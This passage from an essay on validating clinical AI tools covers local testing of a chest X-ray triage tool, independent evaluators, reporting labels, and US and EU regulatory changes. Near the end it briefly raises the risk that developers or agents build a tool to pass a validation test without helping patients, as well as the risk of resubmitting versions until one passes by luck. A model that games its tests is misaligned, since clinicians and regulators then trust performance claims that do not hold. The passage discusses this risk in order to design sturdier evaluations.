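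The hospital has cheaper ways to strengthen the link. It could check whether patients with cleared scans were diagnosed with lung cancer within the next year or two, though it would learn of each miss too late to help that patient. It could also use half of its 1,000 readings on the cleared scans that the tool rated most suspicious, where misses are more likely. The other half should still be chosen at random, because the tool may give a low rating to a scan showing an abnormality it was never trained to detect.

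The main objection to local validation is that it gives the work to those least equipped to do it. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, argues that recent US deregulation does this, saving developers money while health systems have to set up their own vetting. Large teaching hospitals can probably manage that vetting. Some also build their own models, and former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate framework for those models, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

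### Evaluators with no stake in the result

Under the FDA's draft, the company that wants to use a model also tests it and writes the report. The FDA reviews the report, or sometimes the company just keeps it on file in case an inspector asks for it. A reviewer can tell from the report that a test was badly designed, but probably not that the company ran it forty times and reported only the run the model passed.

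Independent evaluators would run the test themselves, or at least repeat it. For medical tools, this could work much as it does in CASP, the protein contest. A university team would hold a collection of scans that no developer had seen, run each company's software on it and publish the result, good or bad. Hospitals could jointly fund the tests, so that the team's income didn't depend on the companies whose products it tested.

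Independent tests sometimes confirm a developer's results. Michigan researchers and others largely confirmed Epic's figures for the second version of its sepsis model, and their result is more convincing because the first Michigan study had shown that the university's researchers would publish unfavorable results. But two studies of one company's product are weak evidence for a general policy, and there seems to be no systematic comparison of developers' tests with independent ones across medical AI.

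A practical objection is that evaluators need the software, and a company can refuse to provide it or use its licence to forbid publication of the results. If enough hospitals refused to buy a tool without an independent test, most companies would probably agree to one. A single hospital that already depends on a company for its records system has much less bargaining power.

An independent evaluator also has to decide what to measure. Epic and the Michigan team disagreed partly because they defined sepsis differently. If the evaluator sets the definition and the pass mark before seeing any results, and gives the company a chance to object, both sides will have fewer grounds for dispute afterwards.

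### Reports and labels

Outsiders can judge a test only if they know how the testers ran it. TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, lists what researchers should report when they develop or test a model that predicts a diagnosis or an outcome, including the number of patients and where they came from. FUTURE-AI offers broader guidance on building medical AI around six principles, which Goisauf lists as fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

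Fewer than half of the FDA's public summaries of AI devices gave a sample size, so hospitals would learn a good deal if companies had to follow even a basic reporting checklist. But researchers can report a bad test in full, and a checklist would not have revealed the leakage in the civil war studies.

Since January 2025, the United States has required something like a nutrition label for some clinical AI. Certified health-record software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show its users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes these facts, which include who built the tool and who paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it.

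The government is now dropping this requirement. The office that certifies health-record software (ONC) finalised a rule called HTI-5 on 26 October 2026, which eliminates the labels, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The $1.55 billion is the expected saving from the whole rule. The office had proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, as Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, but it still eliminated the labels. The changes take effect around the end of the year, according to the text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

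When it proposed the change, the office said that nobody had shown the labels to be clinically useful, according to the law firm Reed Smith. That is a fair point about doctors at the bedside, few of whom will read 31 facts before answering an alert. But a label can also inform the committee that decides whether to switch a tool on. If the label shows that the developer tested a sepsis alert only on adults, a children's hospital can reject the alert without running a study. Less than two years was a short time to find out whether committees used the labels this way.

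The change affects only tools that came with certified record software, because the requirement covered only those (Covington, 2026). A hospital that bought the X-ray tool separately would have had no such label anyway. It can still ask for the same facts and refuse to buy the tool without them.

The European Union has stricter rules, but they don't yet apply. Goisauf concludes that most commercial AI devices in radiology appear to count as high-risk under the AI Act. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions. This would supply part of what the hospital's argument needs. But the amendments described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) came into force in July and delay these duties. The law firm Cooley reports that the starting date for AI in medical devices moved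 from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Tools sold before then may be exempt for longer, because the Act covers existing systems only if their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments also clarify the scope of this grace period. Until the new duties begin, European hospitals must rely on existing medical device law, which requires a CE mark.

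### What reform would cost

Any delay harms patients who would have benefited from a good tool. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year and waits another year for more evidence would find about 140 fewer cancers at that year's screening, although it would probably find many of them later. This is a strong reason to scale the evidence to the risk, as the FDA proposes, and not to require a trial for software that drafts appointment letters.

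Small hospitals see too few abnormal scans to run a large test quickly, even if they can afford one. A hospital that takes 5,000 chest X-rays a year sees about 500 abnormal ones, so it would need six years to collect 3,000. It could instead rely on a shared test for the main claim and use its own scans only to check for gross failure. If it tests 300 abnormal scans and allows up to two misses, a tool that matches the Finnish result will pass 98% of the time, while one that misses 3% of abnormal scans will almost certainly fail. Monitoring is harder to scale down, because rereading 1,000 cleared scans a year would cover more than half of all the scans cleared at a hospital this size.

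Updates would make the original test obsolete, but retesting the X-ray tool takes fairly little work once the scans are labelled. If two radiologists spend two minutes each on 3,000 scans, the labels take 200 hours of work, and a computer can run each new version on them overnight. The FDA draft takes a similar approach for drug factories. After a change, the manufacturer may have to repeat only some of the steps, depending on how much the change affects performance. The manufacturer can also agree with the FDA in advance on which changes it may make without asking. Testing chatbots and agents would still require new conversations for each version.

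Reusing the same scans also makes a bad tool more likely to pass by luck. A version that falls just short of the hospital's claim has about a 4% chance of passing. If a company submitted 20 such versions and their results were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be better than even. Real versions resemble one another, so the true chance would be lower, but evaluators should still publish the number of attempts and replace some of the scans every year.

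Developers may also design a tool to pass the test rather than to help patients, a danger that Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues raise about agents. The hospital's claim leaves room for this, because a tool that flagged every scan would never clear an abnormal one and so would pass without saving any work. The hospital therefore has to add a second requirement, such as that the tool clear at least 30% of normal scans.

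Disagreement among experts is the hardest of these problems to reduce, because the test treats experts' labels as the correct answers. Suppose that 1% of the 3,000 "abnormal" scans are really normal and were mislabeled by an overcautious radiologist. The tool clears about 36% of normal scans, so it would clear about 11 of these 30, and the test would count them as misses. Even a tool that never missed a real abnormality would probably exceed the limit of eight misses. A panel of radiologists should therefore reread every scan that the tool appears to have missed. It should also reread some of the cleared scans labeled normal in the archive, since the first radiologist may have missed an abnormality.

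The panel will still disagree about some scans. One radiologist may call an old, healed rib fracture abnormal, while another may think it not worth mentioning. Using Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues' range of acceptable answers, the panel could let the tool either flag or clear such scans. But the more scans the panel treats this way, the easier the test becomes, so the evaluators should report how many there were and let other radiologists see them.
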